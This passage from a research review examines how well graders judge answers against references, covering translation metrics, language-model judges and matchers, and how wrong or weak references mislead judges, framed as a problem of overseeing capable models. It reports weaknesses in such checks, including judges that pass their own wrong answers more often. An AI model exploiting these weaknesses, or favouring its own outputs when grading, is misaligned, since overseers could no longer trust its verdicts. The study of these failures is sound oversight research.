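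The two TASER entries come closest to a controlled test because they used the same reasoning model, OpenAI's o3, with and without a reference. The reference raised the system-level figure by 0.013 and the segment-level figure by 0.050. MetricX-25, a trained metric entered in both forms, also gained from the reference at both levels, but it gained more at system level. A reference therefore seems to add information that a capable model lacks, even when many other translations would be acceptable.

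How well a grader performs also depends on what it has to decide about a passage. The organisers tested whether graders could detect disastrous translations, meaning those an annotator had rated below 10. They used F1, which is high only if a grader catches most of the disasters and raises few false alarms, and gave each grader the threshold that suited it best. For translations from English into Serbian, some of which were in the wrong script, a second human annotator scored 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, Claude 4 73%, YiSi-1 47% and BLEU 18%. The language models did much better on this task than comparison with a reference, although they were worse at ordering translations of the same passage.

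Professional annotators often disagree about how bad a translation is, which limits all these figures. On English–Russian, the second annotator scored only 13% at finding the translations that the first had rated below 10, no better than Sentinel-src, which had not seen the translations. Low agreement between a grader and one annotator can therefore mean that the grader is poor, that the annotator is inconsistent, or both.

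The organisers also worked out how large a score difference between two systems has to be to be meaningful. A BLEU difference of 0.87 is enough to be 80% confident that the difference is statistically significant in BLEU itself, but it takes a difference of 3.0 to be 80% confident that annotators would also find a significant difference. Researchers have commonly treated a difference of 0.5 as an improvement.

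### When the candidate is better than the reference

A comparison score measures how far a candidate is from the reference, so it can't reward a candidate for being better than the reference. Suppose annotators would give the reference 80 and a candidate 95. A second candidate that copied the reference word for word would also deserve 80, but BLEU would give it the highest possible score. The better candidate would lose points for each improvement, because each one departs from the reference.

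Translation systems are now good enough to outrank human references regularly. The WMT25 annotators rated the human references alongside the machine translations instead of treating the references as the standard. The reference alone ranked first in five language pairs, including English–Arabic and English–Icelandic. But it ranked between 9th and 11th of 19 for English–Russian, between 11th and 13th of 19 for English–Chinese, and between 9th and 12th of 21 for Czech–German.

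Lavie and colleagues compared each grader's system-level agreement in the five pairs with top-ranked references and the three with low-ranked ones. Agreement was 0.143 to 0.163 lower with the low-ranked references for all five metrics based on word overlap or similar representations. It fell by no more than 0.043 for any other grader. The graders that improved most, by 0.112 to 0.201, all worked without references.

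The comparison covers only eight language pairs, and they differ in other ways. Language models have seen far more Russian, Chinese and German than Icelandic or Estonian, which could explain why the graders built on them improved, but not why the overlap metrics got worse on the same translations. A weak reference is the most natural explanation for the overlap metrics' decline, though strong systems that are close in quality are also harder to rank.

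These three language pairs are the most relevant part of the contest for oversight, because the reference translations were worse than many of the translations being scored. An overseer less capable than the model it checks has the same problem whenever it writes the reference itself.

### The 2026 contest

In 2026 the organisers stopped using references that people had translated from scratch. The WMT26 (2026) task description says any references will be machine translations that people have corrected or software has selected. It also describes a new rating method, in which annotators see three translations of a passage side by side. Agreement figures from 2026 are therefore not directly comparable with those from 2025.

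For *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) made reference translations for language pairs that had none. Seven models translated 3,277 documents under various prompts, three metrics that need no reference scored the results, and a program picked one translation of each document. A language detector flagged 154 of the first version's picks as being in the wrong language. Nine of these were false alarms, because Indonesian and Malay are similar. Most of the others were in fluent Russian or Ukrainian when they should have been in Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. None of the three metrics had detected the problem, and adding a penalty for the wrong language removed it.

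Human annotators later rated the references. When the program had kept a translation by one of the most capable models, the reference was about as good as the translations by the best systems in the contest; otherwise it was up to 17 points worse. Anyone who compares systems with the weaker references will again face the problem of candidates that are better than the reference, which in this case is machine-made.

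To choose a metric for the selection, Kanojia and colleagues tested all three on the 2025 human ratings. On pairs of translations, the metrics gave the better score to the one annotators preferred between 56% and 58% of the time. Across all the candidate translations for 2026, the three metrics agreed closely with one another, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.87, but mainly because all of them scored broken translations worse than usable ones. Among the best translations of 2025, the correlation with human ratings was 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. Correlations are always lower when all the translations are good (these averaged 94 out of 100), but xCOMET's and CometKiwi's are so low that the two metrics are almost useless for choosing among them. Mathur and colleagues' warning about outliers applies here too, except that the outliers are broken translations instead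 of bad systems.

*Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on a family of translation models, cites the organisers' report on the 2026 graders, which is subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. At system level, these models agreed with human ratings better than human annotators agreed with one another.

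One part of the 2026 contest asks whether a passage is free of errors, which is the kind of verdict an overseer needs. Even a grader that ranks passages well needs a threshold for this, and the right threshold may change with the human standard. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) compares two graders that separate good from bad translations about equally well overall. One keeps most of its accuracy when the threshold moves a little, while the other loses accuracy quickly on either side of its best setting. Garland and Berger entered the kind that is less sensitive to the threshold, accepting slightly lower peak accuracy, because they couldn't know in advance how strict the new human ratings would be.

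Developers are already moving away from references. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from Cohere, cites the WMT25 findings as a reason to give up xCOMET and MetricX. It instead uses GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to score each translation without a reference. The 2025 results support this choice for comparing whole systems, but they give much less support for trusting such a judge to rank two translations of the same passage.

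### Short answers with one correct answer

Chandak and colleagues studied short answers, where agreement is much easier to define because each answer is either correct or not. They measured it with *Scott's pi*, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the share of answers on which two graders give the same verdict, and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If *m* is the average of the two graders' pass rates, *P*ₑ = *m*² + (1 − *m*)². The agreement coefficient is 1 when the graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

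The correction is necessary because a useless grader can be right most of the time. If 70% of a model's answers are correct, a grader that passes everything is right 70% of the time, but its pi is about −0.18. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) includes a real example in its results for BLEURT, a trained similarity metric, with a pass threshold of 0.5. BLEURT gave the right verdict on 85% of answers to AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, but on only 18% of answers to ASDiv, a set of simple word problems. A grader that rejects nearly everything would produce this pattern, because most models fail AIME and solve ASDiv.

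Chandak and colleagues first graded the answers of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to the hardest questions in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Their standard was Math-Verify, a program that tests whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. They compared several ways of grading with it:

| Grading method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) as a matcher | 0.98 |
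| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) as a matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without a reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, one option at a time | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, picking the option the model finds most probable | 0.07 |

About half of the answers were correct, so *P*ₑ is close to 0.5. A pi of 0.97 therefore means agreement on about 98 or 99 answers in 100, and 0.72 means agreement on about 86. The reference mattered far more than model size, since a tiny matcher did much better than a judge with almost 400 times as many parameters.

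In multiple choice, as in translation, the average scores are close but individual verdicts often differ. When Qwen2.5-7B had to accept or reject each option separately, its accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% that matching gave. Yet a pi of 0.43 means that multiple choice gave the wrong verdict on more than a quarter of the questions. The averages were close because its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

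An example in the paper helps explain why matching is so much easier than judging. A physics question asks for the total change in entropy when a gas slowly doubles its volume at a constant temperature. The reference answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. The model Gemma 3 gives a tidy derivation ending in 2.89 joules per kelvin, which is the change for the gas alone. A judge without a reference has to notice that "total" includes the surroundings, while a matcher only has to see that 2.89 isn't 0.

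### Results with human graders

MATH answers are numbers and formulas, which software can compare. To test matching on answers in ordinary language, Chandak and colleagues used MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. They removed the multiple-choice options and collected answers from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. For MMLU-Pro, each model answered a different 200 of the 800 selected questions. For GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, all four models answered every question, giving 792 answers.

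Screening for specific questions with one correct answer left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. Two of the researchers independently graded all the answers, rating on a five-point scale whether each matched the reference. They could search the web and use a calculator, and they spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro question and five on each GPQA-Diamond question, which came with four answers.

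On both sets, the larger DeepSeek and Llama matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Qwen3-4B, a small model, came close. Judges without a reference did worse, and multiple choice did worse still. When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were false acceptances. These are more dangerous for oversight than false rejections because the wrong answers go unnoticed.

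Changing the grading method also changed the model rankings. Several open models fell when they had to write their own answers, while some of the smaller commercial ones rose. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20%. Using a different language model as the matcher did not significantly change the rankings.

### How far these results support matching

The human graders marked answers against the reference answer. Their instructions were to be strict about format and detail, allow numerical answers an error of up to 1%, and consult the original multiple-choice options when in doubt. Math-Verify also compares each answer with the reference. In all three tests, therefore, the matcher was judged by another method of matching answers to the same reference.

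When a reference is wrong, a matcher that follows it agrees with the standard, while a judge that accepts the correct answer counts as mistaken. This favours matchers, but wrong references are unlikely to explain the whole difference on MATH. DeepSeek-V3 disagreed with the standard on about 14% of answers as a judge and about 1% as a matcher. Wrong references would have to affect about one answer in eight to account for that gap, so most of the judge's disagreements were probably real errors.

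The selection of questions matters more for how widely the result applies. In each set, more than a third of the questions that the human graders examined failed the screening, and the published agreement figures leave them out. On many of these questions, a matcher would have to grade a reasonable answer that differed from the reference, or the question would be too vague to settle what counts as the same answer.

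The judge's result also depends on the age of the models tested. Chandak and colleagues found that models are about as good at checking an answer without a reference as they are at producing one, so stronger models than DeepSeek-V3 (2024) and o4-mini (2025) should make better judges. Matching has less to gain from stronger models because it depends much less on the grader's knowledge of the subject. The matcher still needs some ability, though. Llama 2, a model from 2023, only equalled or slightly beat multiple choice when used as a matcher.

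Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues support the main result with a much larger set of answers, from 36 models on 15 tasks. They used a language model, Nemotron-Super, as their standard and gave it the question, the reference and the candidate answer. To test it, 11 people produced 3,212 labels for a sample of the answers and agreed with the model 97.5% of the time. This figure is not corrected for chance, but the sample covered both easy and hard tasks, so a grader that always gave the same verdict could not have reached it.

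The same study shows that rules can be poor at this apparently simple comparison. The team told the models to end with the words "Final answer:", extracted what followed, and compared it with the reference using exact matching, ROUGE or Math-Verify, depending on the task. On questions about a given text, these rules gave the correct verdict 67% to 77% of the time, while a small language model trained for the purpose (210 million parameters) did so 88% to 91% of the time.

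The rules' errors also varied across models, so averaging can't remove them. Llama 3 70B lost 30 percentage points on mathematics, nearly all because the software couldn't find its final answer. Gemma 3 4B followed the format when answering questions about a text but still lost 31 points because its answers were wordier than the references. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-32B fell 18 places in the ranking of 36 models, while Gemma 3 4B rose 6. A developer who used these rules to choose a model would partly be selecting for the format of its answers.

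These failures also raise doubt about Math-Verify, which Chandak and colleagues used as their standard on MATH. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' study, text extraction with Math-Verify gave the correct verdict on only 73% of MATH answers. If it had failed that often for Chandak and colleagues, two language models could hardly have agreed with it on 98% or 99% of answers. More likely, their software found the final answer more reliably because they graded a single model. The figure of 0.97 therefore applies to a matcher that receives a clearly marked final answer to a question with one correct solution.

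## Tests that keep the reference and change the answer

Controlled tests avoid the weaknesses of human ratings. A researcher takes an answer known to agree with the reference, changes it in a specific way and runs the comparator on the result. If the change keeps the meaning, the comparator should still accept the answer, and if the change makes the answer wrong, the comparator should reject it. Researchers need both tests because a comparator that accepted everything would pass the first, and one that rejected everything would pass the second.

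### Harmless rewrites of correct answers

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tests programs that check answers to mathematics problems. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers using 43 rules. About 3,000 came from standard collections of problems, and Xin made up the other 2,000 because sets and intervals are rare in those collections. Many of the rules make changes that can't affect the mathematics, such as adding a full stop or a line break, or printing a fraction in larger type. Each rule guarantees that the rewrite is equivalent to the original, so every rejection is the checker's error and nobody has to judge individual cases.

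The audit covered four checkers. One removes formatting and compares the remaining characters. Another, a cascade, tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra. The other two are settings of Math-Verify: the default, which reads LaTeX (the code in which mathematicians typeset formulas), and one that reads only plain expressions. Some checkers aren't built for every kind of answer, so Xin scored each one on the kinds it is meant to handle. Xin's rejection rates for the remaining kinds also make it possible to work out a score on all 31,266 equivalent rewrites:

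| Checker | Accepted, within its scope | Accepted, all rewrites | Main cause of failures within its scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| String comparison | 95.2% | 87% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87% | Crashes |
| Math-Verify, default | 79.9% | 80% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 42% | Spaces and punctuation |

Xin describes the range from 53.8% to 95.2% as a difference on identical inputs, but the inputs differ because each checker's scope leaves out different rewrites. On the full set, the range is slightly wider and the string comparison no longer ranks first. Without the made-up answers, the range within scope narrows to 31 points, from 57.5% to 88.3%. The gap between the two Math-Verify settings is more stable, at 26 points or more on every version of the test.

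The two settings disagreed on 49.9% of all the rewrites. About a quarter of the rewrites (8,313) were of kinds that the plain-expression setting isn't meant to handle, and it rejected 92% of them. On the rest, Xin's figures imply that the settings disagreed about 36% of the time. So a developer who reports only that Math-Verify graded the answers leaves out the choice of setting, which can reverse more than a third of the verdicts on rewrites like these.

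Spaces and punctuation cause 93% of the failures in Math-Verify's default setting. For example, it accepts one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejects it when a full stop follows. Fixing these failures would raise the setting's acceptance rate from 79.9% to about 98.6%. An earlier guide from Hugging Face, the company that publishes Math-Verify, reported that a checker accepted only about 94% of reference answers when it compared each one with itself, and attributed the failures to the difficulty of reading LaTeX formulas.

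The cascade failed for a different reason. It crashed or ran out of time on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites and was right about all the rest. An overseer can send the failed cases to another checker if the software reports them separately, but if it records a crash as a wrong answer, the overseer can't tell the two apart.

Other rewrites test whether a checker can find the answer. When Xin put the answer in a box, as models often do, Math-Verify accepted 75% of the boxed answers under its default setting and 8% under its other setting, and the string comparison accepted none. Adding "The answer is" in front of the answer reduced acceptance to between 28% and 49% for the same three checkers. Xin doesn't count these rejections as errors, because some of the programs expect other software to extract the answer first. None of the figures is an error rate on real responses, because full stops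 and boxes appear in those at different rates than in the test.

Language models handle varied formats much better. Zhao and colleagues compared graders on four sets of responses labelled correct or incorrect. Exact matching averaged 57% accuracy and Math-Verify 66%, while GPT-5.4-Mini, a small OpenAI model used as a matcher, averaged 91%. These figures count both false rejections and false acceptances as errors, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from formatting.

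Zhao and colleagues then added small programs for errors that the matcher kept making, which raised the average to 93%. Before accepting a program, they tested it on the kind of answer it was written for and on near misses, which looked similar but differed in, say, the unit or the endpoint of an interval. The program had to judge the near misses correctly or leave them to the language model. The near misses were included because a checker that is made more tolerant often starts to accept real errors.

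### When tolerance lets a wrong number through

The cascade in Xin's audit has exactly this fault. Its numerical step accepts a number *x* as equal to the reference *a* if

|*x* − *a*| ≤ 0.0001 × |*a*|

This rule suits measurements, where a difference of 0.01% is usually harmless. But the permitted error grows with the reference. For a reference of 500, it is 0.05, so an answer of 501 fails. For a reference of 10,000, it is 1, so an answer of 10,001 passes. For a reference of 250,000, it is 25.

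Xin tested the rule with answers that were off by one. The cascade rejected all 1,081 answers whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected every answer. The cascade's overall false acceptance rate was therefore 16%, which doesn't describe its performance on either group. A test with only references below 10,000 would have missed the fault.

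If a problem asks how many ways some objects can be arranged and the answer is 10,000, then 10,001 is just as wrong as 11 would be if the answer were 10. Requiring whole numbers to match exactly would catch this error, but it would also reject good estimates when the reference is a rounded measurement. The right rule therefore depends on the question, as it did for 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π.

### Errors planted in translations

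There are far more ways to make a small change that matters in ordinary language. Translation researchers study them with *challenge sets*, collections of test cases built around particular errors. *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) uses 31,000 examples translated into English from ten languages. The researchers corrected translations from Google Translate where necessary, then made exactly one change to each, drawn from 35 kinds. One change moves the founding of the Chinese consulate in Houston from 1979 to 1997. A metric detects the error only if it scores the changed translation lower than the unchanged one, so a tie counts as a miss.

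*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) is a larger set of 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs. Each example again has a better and a worse translation, but the better one is often worded differently from the reference and may contain minor faults. A comparator therefore has to give a real error more weight than a harmless difference in wording.

ACES reports results as a score between −1 and 1:

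τ = (detected − missed) / (detected + missed)

The detection rate is therefore (1 + τ) / 2, and a τ of 0 means 50%, the same as guessing. The table shows the ACES results as detection rates, beside those from DEMETR. DEMETR's "critical" errors include added or removed negations, wrong numbers, replaced names, antonyms and missing nouns or verbs. The last column covers what ACES calls hallucinations, which include wrong names and numbers.

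| Metric | Type | DEMETR: critical errors | DEMETR: missing phrase | ACES: omissions | ACES: hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Word overlap | 80% | 79% | 72% | 29% |
| chrF | Character overlap | 91% | 93% | 89% | 43% |
| BERTScore | Learned representations | 98% | 94% | 88% | 47% |
| BLEURT-20 | Trained on human ratings | 99% | 97% | 91% | 57% |
| MetricX (largest version) | Trained on human ratings | not tested | not tested | 77% | 86% |
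| COMETKiwi | Trained on human ratings, no reference | not tested | not tested | 92% | 75% |

On DEMETR, the metrics that use neural networks detect nearly all critical errors, while BLEU misses one in five. BLEU can miss an error even when nothing else in the sentence changes, because the changed word may not have matched the reference before the change. If the reference has "established" and the translation has "founded", changing "founded" to "closed" removes no shared words, so the score stays the same.

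Omissions are relatively easy to detect in both sets because removing a phrase usually removes words that matched the reference. Metrics based on word and character overlap are less reliable at detecting smaller omissions. When Karpinska and colleagues deleted a single adjective or adverb, these metrics detected between 54% and 84% of the deletions.

The hallucination results are much worse, and three of the comparators do no better than guessing. One reason is that a correct synonym and a serious error can look equally different from the reference. In one ACES example, the speaker "hated" school in the reference, "loathed" it in the correct translation and "loved" it in the wrong one. Each translation differs from the reference by one word, so BLEU gives both the same score. In the category that includes such antonyms, BLEU detects only 12% of errors. Ties count as misses, so this low rate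 doesn't mean BLEU usually scores the wrong translation higher.

Sometimes the wrong translation is closer in wording to the reference. Another ACES reference reads "Real noise appeals to the old". The correct translation is "The real noise attracts the elderly", and the wrong one is "Real noise appeals to the young and appalls the old". Amrhein and colleagues also tested translations that nearly copied the reference but changed its meaning. Metrics that used a reference detected about 53% of these on average, even with simple overlap metrics excluded, while metrics without a reference detected about 62%.

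The clearest evidence that the reference causes the problem comes from examples that pair the same wrong translation with two versions of the correct one. One version repeats the key word from the reference, and the other uses a synonym. Switching to the synonym lowered the detection rates of metrics that use a reference by 11 percentage points for hallucinations, 16 for overly literal translations and 22 for untranslated words. Detection rates for metrics that don't use a reference rose by 2 to 6 points. A comparator may therefore seem better at finding errors than it is when the correct answers repeat the reference's wording.

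A reference can also leave out the fact needed to judge an answer. In German, the word for "baker" shows whether the baker is a woman, but the English reference "The manager fired the baker" doesn't. A comparator that relies on the reference has no basis for choosing between translations with "female baker" and "male baker". On examples like this, seven metrics that use a reference chose correctly about 54% of the time on average, although most of them also receive the original sentence. Seven metrics without a reference averaged about 70%. In oversight, the same problem arises whenever the overseer's own answer is less specific than the model's.

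Removing the reference doesn't guarantee better results. In DEMETR, COMET-QE, which uses no reference, detected 84% of critical errors but could not reliably tell a correct translation from an unrelated sentence. PRISM-QE, which also uses no reference, detected 97% of critical errors. No metric in ACES was best on every kind of error, and Amrhein and colleagues recommend combining several. Moghe, Fazla and colleagues warn in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* (2025) that averages over large test sets often don't show where a metric is strong or weak.

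Lavie and colleagues describe four challenge sets from the 2025 contest that tested other weaknesses. One of them, GAMBIT+, tests whether a harmless rewrite changes a grader's score. It takes sentences that don't state a worker's gender and provides a masculine and a feminine translation of each. The two should score nearly the same, but the average gap ranged from under 4% for some graders to over 100% for another. Most graders favoured the masculine version overall, although the pattern often reversed for jobs such as nursing and cleaning.

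### A detected error can still pass

DEMETR and ACES give a metric both a good translation and a bad one to compare. An overseer with only one candidate answer has to judge that answer's score against a threshold, so how far an error lowers the score matters as much as whether it lowers it.

Karpinska and colleagues measured the drop relative to the one caused by replacing the translation with an empty string:

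*z* = (score of unchanged translation − score of changed translation) / (score of unchanged translation − score of empty string)

For BERTScore, *z* is 0.044 for a wrong number and 0.067 for a pronoun of the wrong gender, but 0.33 for lowercasing the whole sentence, which hardly affects its meaning. Across the metrics based on neural networks, *z* ranges from 0.004 to 0.07 for wrong numbers and from 0.09 to 0.72 for repeating the last word four times.

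Suppose a correct translation scores 0.90 and an empty string scores 0.10. With BERTScore's *z* values, a wrong number reduces the score by 0.044 × 0.80, to about 0.86, and changing the text to lower case reduces it to about 0.64. A threshold of 0.80 would accept the translation with the wrong number and reject the harmless lower-case version. Any threshold high enough to reject the wrong number would also reject the lower-case version. BERTScore can therefore detect 98% of critical errors in paired comparisons and still be a poor test of whether a single answer is correct.

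### Why longer answers hide errors better

DEMETR's reference sentences are 15 to 25 words long, so each word has a noticeable effect on the score. In a longer answer, one wrong word or clause has less effect. If the score is the average of *n* equally weighted parts, one completely wrong part lowers it by 1/*n*, so a 40-clause answer could have eight wrong clauses and still meet a pass threshold of 0.8.

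BLEU works a little differently, because one changed word breaks several runs of words. In a 20-word text that otherwise copies the reference, changing a word near the middle breaks 1 of 20 words, 2 of 19 pairs, 3 of 18 runs of three and 4 of 17 runs of four. BLEU combines the four shares that remain by multiplying them and taking the fourth root:

(19/20 × 17/19 × 15/18 × 13/17)^(1/4) ≈ 0.86

In a 200-word text, the same change gives a score of about 0.99. A correct answer in different words would score far lower, as the drug-advice example showed on a small scale.

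An error can have even less effect when the metric uses learned representations. BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. If "1997" has a similarity of 0.9 to "1979" and nothing else changes, the average falls by 0.005 in a 20-word text and by 0.0005 in a 200-word one. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) lists errors that a fluent translation can contain while staying close to the reference, including omissions and wrong numbers, dates, names and units.

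A language model doesn't have to average over words, so a judge or matcher could in principle reject a long answer because of one wrong clause. Results from the 2025 translation contest suggest that finding the clause is hard. One task asked graders to mark the exact characters that were wrong in each translation, which was usually a paragraph long. The entry with the best average was a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3. About 28% of the characters it marked were also marked by the human annotator, and it found only 11% of the characters the annotator had marked. For a second human annotator, the two figures were 47% and 48%.

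The reference made little difference here. With each passage weighted equally, the Gemma entry scored 13.5% with a reference and 14.4% without one. Reasoning models from OpenAI reached 30%, far below the second annotator's 72%. But exact marking is demanding because a grader can recognise that a sentence is wrong and still mark different words from the annotator. The two human annotators also agreed poorly on some language pairs, scoring about 12% for English–Japanese and English–Chinese.

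Another set from the contest, CoDrift, tests translations that start accurately and then continue with fluent but irrelevant text. Lavie and colleagues report that widely used graders that work without a reference often gave these translations high scores. Comparison with a reference may help catch such additions, because a phrase with no counterpart in the reference lowers an overlap score however fluent it is. On ACES examples with an added phrase, BERTScore detected 94% of the errors and BLEU 87%, while COMET-QE, which uses no reference, detected 23%.

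### Comparing one claim at a time

An obvious remedy is to split a long answer into claims and compare each one with the reference. A wrong date then makes one short claim false instead of slightly lowering the score of a whole page. The comparisons are also short, and language models handled short comparisons well in Chandak and colleagues' tests.

ACES offers some indirect support for checking details separately. KG-BERTScore, which compares names on their own and adds the result to a general similarity score, ranked highest overall among the metrics tested. It detected 69% of hallucinations, against 47% for BERTScore. This difference can't be attributed to the separate check of names alone, because KG-BERTScore compares the translation with the original sentence, while BERTScore compares it with a reference.

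After splitting the answer into claims, the overseer still has to combine the verdicts. If 39 of 40 claims match, the average is 97.5%, so averaging hides the error again. Requiring every claim to match catches almost every wrong answer, but it can also reject many correct ones because the matcher makes mistakes. Suppose the matcher judges each claim correctly 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent. A fully correct answer then passes about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰), and an answer with one wrong claim passes less than 1% of the time. To pass 95% of fully correct answers, the matcher would have to accept correct claims about 99.87% of the time.

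A more practical use is to show the overseer which claims failed. In a fully correct answer, the same 98% matcher wrongly flags fewer than one claim on average (40 × 0.02 = 0.8). Checking a flagged claim directly takes much less work than checking the whole answer, and the matcher still flags a wrong claim 98% of the time.

To find omissions, the overseer must also split the reference into claims and look for each one in the candidate answer, because splitting the candidate produces only the claims it contains. This comparison again has trouble with questions that have many good answers, because a candidate that makes different but equally suitable points will appear to have left things out. If the candidate makes a correct claim that the reference neither supports nor contradicts, the overseer can confirm it only by checking it directly.

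Splitting an answer into claims can also remove the information that makes it wrong. One ACES sentence recommends coffee in the morning and chamomile tea at night, and the wrong translation swaps the drinks. If the software lists "drink coffee" and "drink chamomile tea" as separate claims, the correct and wrong translations produce the same list. Another example explains that a fish tank took longer to clean than a dog cage "because it was dirtier". To turn the reason into a standalone claim, the software has to work out what "it" refers to, which is what the wrong translation gets wrong. In a third, a regulation that "could" end a freedom becomes one that "will" end it, and a summary of the claim that drops the verb's uncertainty would hide the change.

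Claim-by-claim comparison is therefore most useful for facts that stand on their own, such as dates, quantities and names. An argument can draw the wrong conclusion from statements that are all true, so an overseer also has to check the connections between the claims.

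## Tests that keep the answer and change the reference

The tests so far changed the answer and kept a reference that was assumed to be right. Keeping the answer and changing the reference shows how much the verdict depends on the reference. Two teams have done this with language models as judges. One varied who wrote the reference, and the other replaced true references with false ones.

### No reference, the judge's own answer or an expert's

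For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) first needed hard questions with clear answers. Financial professionals wrote 160 from scratch, spending about an hour on each question and its reference answer. One is about how a company should account for telephones it leases for two years. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, the set of conversational questions that Zheng and colleagues used to test judges. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people labelled each of the 1,200 responses "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure".

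Five of the six models then acted as judges. Each graded the same responses with no reference, with a reference it had written itself, and with the human-written reference. In *single grading*, the judge decides whether one response is correct. In *pairwise grading*, it sees one correct and one incorrect response to the same question and has to pick the correct one.

The team measured agreement with the human labels using *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance in almost the same way as Scott's pi. These are the results for GPT-4o, the strongest of the six models on the finance questions:

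| Task | Questions | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | All | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Single | Those GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Pairwise | All | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Pairwise | Those GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Pairwise | Those GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

About half of the responses were correct, so in single grading a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to judging roughly 74% of responses correctly, and a kappa of 0.68 to roughly 84%.

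GPT-4o's own answer was almost as useful a reference as the expert's when GPT-4o could answer the question, and close to useless when it couldn't. In pairwise grading, it may have been worse than no reference on the questions GPT-4o couldn't answer. All five judges agreed less with the human labels on such questions when they used their own answer than when they had no reference, although the differences are small compared with their margins of error. A likely reason is that a wrong reference leads the judge to prefer whichever response is closer to its own mistake. Lin and colleagues also found, on other tests, that grading against the judge's own answer improved accuracy where that answer was right and reduced it where it was wrong.

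A good reference can also make up for a weaker judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, answered 46% of the finance questions correctly, compared with 68% for GPT-4o. With the human reference, it scored 0.63 in single grading, higher than GPT-4o with no reference or with its own. In pairwise grading, the small model scored 0.56, above GPT-4o without a reference (0.47) but below GPT-4o with its own answer (0.64).

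Even with a reference, the method for comparing responses to it must be competent. Choosing the response in each pair that was more similar to the human reference gave a kappa of 0.26 with ROUGE, 0.02 with BLEU, and 0.38 with the best metric based on learned representations. The weakest language model reached 0.50 with the same reference.

### The labellers saw the human reference too

Under their guidelines, the labellers had to grade responses only against the human reference, and to enter the grade "as if the reference is correct" even when they had found an error in it. A response that reached the right result by steps that disagreed with the reference also counted as incorrect.

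A judge given the human reference was therefore using the same document as the people it was compared with. The comparison rewards the judge for following the reference even where the reference is wrong, as in Chandak and colleagues' tests. The rise from 0.48 to 0.68 measures how much better the judge reproduced grading against that reference, and it probably overstates how much better the judge became at recognising correct answers.

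One comparison suggests that the shared document doesn't explain most of the gain. For the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues replaced the human references with GPT-4o's answers. Agreement was 0.61, compared with 0.69 with the human references and 0.46 with no reference. GPT-4o's answers therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement, although the labellers had not used them as their standard. However, the labellers had approved those answers by checking them against the human references, so the two standards were not fully independent. The comparison also leaves out the questions GPT-4o got wrong, where the human reference helped most.

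The team also edited the human references to make them wrong while keeping their style. Agreement on the same questions fell to 0.21, mainly because judges rejected correct responses. Agreement was higher, at 0.50, when the reference was taken at random from another question. The judges could apparently disregard an unrelated reference, but one with a believable mistake misled them.

Krumdick and colleagues saw several exceptions, all with GPT-4o. In one, the edited reference confused annuities, which pay a regular income, with individual retirement accounts. GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and passed a response that defined both correctly, even though its prompt said the reference was always correct.

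Judges were also more likely to pass wrong answers when grading their own responses. The difference in how often they passed their own wrong answers and other models' was largest when they used their own reference or none, and smaller with a human reference. Badshah and Sajjad had reported in *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) no significant favouritism of this kind when the judge had a reference, and that models could judge accurately even on questions they had failed. The later study's results agree with the second finding but suggest that a human reference reduces favouritism without removing it.

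### Errors in MT-Bench's model-written references

GPT-4 wrote the reference answers that come with MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, following Zheng and colleagues' method of having the judge answer separately. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 and found that 15 of them (37.5%) either were wrong or reached the right final answer through invalid reasoning.

An inconsistent reference does less harm if the judge compares only final answers, so fewer than 37.5% of the questions may have unreliable verdicts. Having the judge answer separately keeps the candidate's mistakes out of the reference, but not the judge's own. Human answer keys also contain errors, but here the team could correct the references by rewriting and verifying them.

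Krumdick and colleagues suggest having a model write each reference and a person verify it, which takes less work than writing every reference by hand. This works only if the person can tell whether the reference is right. For an overseer checking a model more capable than itself, verifying the reference may be as hard as checking the candidate answer directly.

### Replacing true references with false ones

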